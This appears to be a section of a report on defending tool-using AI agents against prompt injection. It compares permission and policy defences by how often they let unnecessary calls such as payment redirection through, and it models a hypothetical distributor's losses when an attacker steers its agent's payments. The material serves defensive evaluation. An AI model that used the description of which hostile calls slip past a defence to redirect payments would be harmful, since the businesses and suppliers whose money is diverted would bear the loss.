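Suppose the defence faces three unnecessary calls: reading the wrong file, checking the balance and redirecting a payment. If it blocks both reads but allows the payment, its leakage is 27/29, or 93%. If it blocks only the payment, its leakage is 2/29, or 7%. A defence that refused everything would have no leakage, so *Ajar* also reports the share of necessary calls that get through.

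The table gives results for five defences with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policies, and for two simple lists for comparison. An attack counts as open if the defence would allow every call the attack needs.

| Defence | How it decides | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Attacks left open | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call against the user's request | 8.1% | 96% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
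| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 70% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | A model writes a policy and updates it as results arrive | 10.3% | 90% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | A model writes one policy for the task | 11.1% | 72% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | A model judges each call, with no policy for the task | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
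| List of permitted tools | Checks only the tool's name | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
| List of exact permitted calls | Checks the tool and every value | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | Not measured |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. So a company cannot infer a defence's leakage from how much it interferes with ordinary work. CaMeL left the fewest attacks open of the five, but refused three in ten necessary calls. The list of exact calls shows that a defence can have low leakage and still be usable, but Sharma and colleagues wrote it from the benchmark's answers, which a company would not have for future tasks.

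Progent can update an agent's permissions as the agent works. After the agent has read a file, for example, Progent can narrow the permission to that file. When Sharma and colleagues switched these updates off, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls allowed hardly changed.

An attack success rate can hide which hostile calls a defence would allow, because the rate depends on the model as well as the defence. If the model ignores the attacker's text, it never makes the hostile call, and the test doesn't show whether the defence would have allowed it. A standard *AgentDojo* attack failed against the agent that Sharma and colleagues used even with no defence, so a defence that allowed every call would have had a perfect score. Hostile calls that the defence allows would become dangerous as soon as someone found a better attack or stole the agent's credentials.

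The ranking of the first four defences is uncertain, because their margins of error overlap and the same defence could give different answers when the researchers repeated a run. The benchmark confirmed only 27% of the labels marking calls as necessary or unnecessary, and the rest came from *Ajar*'s own rules. The tests draw their values from the simulated accounts and the benchmark's attacks, so they leave out other values that an attacker might invent.

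Leakage is also an average, so a leakage of 8% does not mean that the distributor would lose 8% of $3 million. An attacker would look for payments that the defence allows, and needs only one useful one. The weights do not depend on the amount paid, so an unnecessary payment of one cent counts as much as one of $20,000. The distributor could adapt the method by testing a copy of its payment system with a series of payments the company does not owe, and recording the largest amount that gets through.

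### The distributor's loss with one limit at a time

Without new safeguards, the hypothetical distributor could lose $3 million in payments over three working days, before recovering any of the money. The table adds one safeguard at a time and assumes that the attacker directs the agent's tool calls. Unlike the dishonest supplier, the outsider has no account on file.

| Safeguard | Loss to an outsider | Loss to a dishonest supplier |
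|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $3 million |
| Stricter instructions, an injection filter or a better-trained model | $3 million | $3 million |
| Credentials that expire after an hour | $3 million | $3 million |
| Approval based only on the agent's summary | $3 million | $3 million |
| A limit of $5,000 per payment | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Matching every payment to a genuine unpaid invoice | $600,000 | About $600,000 |
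| A five-day hold on new bank details | Nothing within the three days | $3 million |

The lower payment limit gives 3 × 50 × $5,000 = $750,000. A clerk would have to handle genuine bills above $5,000, so the extra work depends on how many there are.

Matching invoices to purchase orders and delivery records stops the attacker from inventing debts or inflating amounts, but the attacker can still divert the genuine payments, worth $600,000 over three days. The payment system must do the matching itself, using records that the agent cannot edit, and must mark each invoice as paid so that nobody can use it twice.

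The hold stops diverted payments while it lasts, but it doesn't stop false payments to an account already on file. It may also delay payment to suppliers who really have changed banks. If the distributor also used matching, which blocks the false payments, neither attacker could steal anything within the three days.

A longer compromise would outlast the hold. If the hold counts working days and nobody notices the attack for ten of them, an outsider could collect money on the last five. The hold alone would cut the loss from $10 million to $5 million. Adding matching would cut it to $1 million, because the outsider could divert only the genuine payments on those five days.
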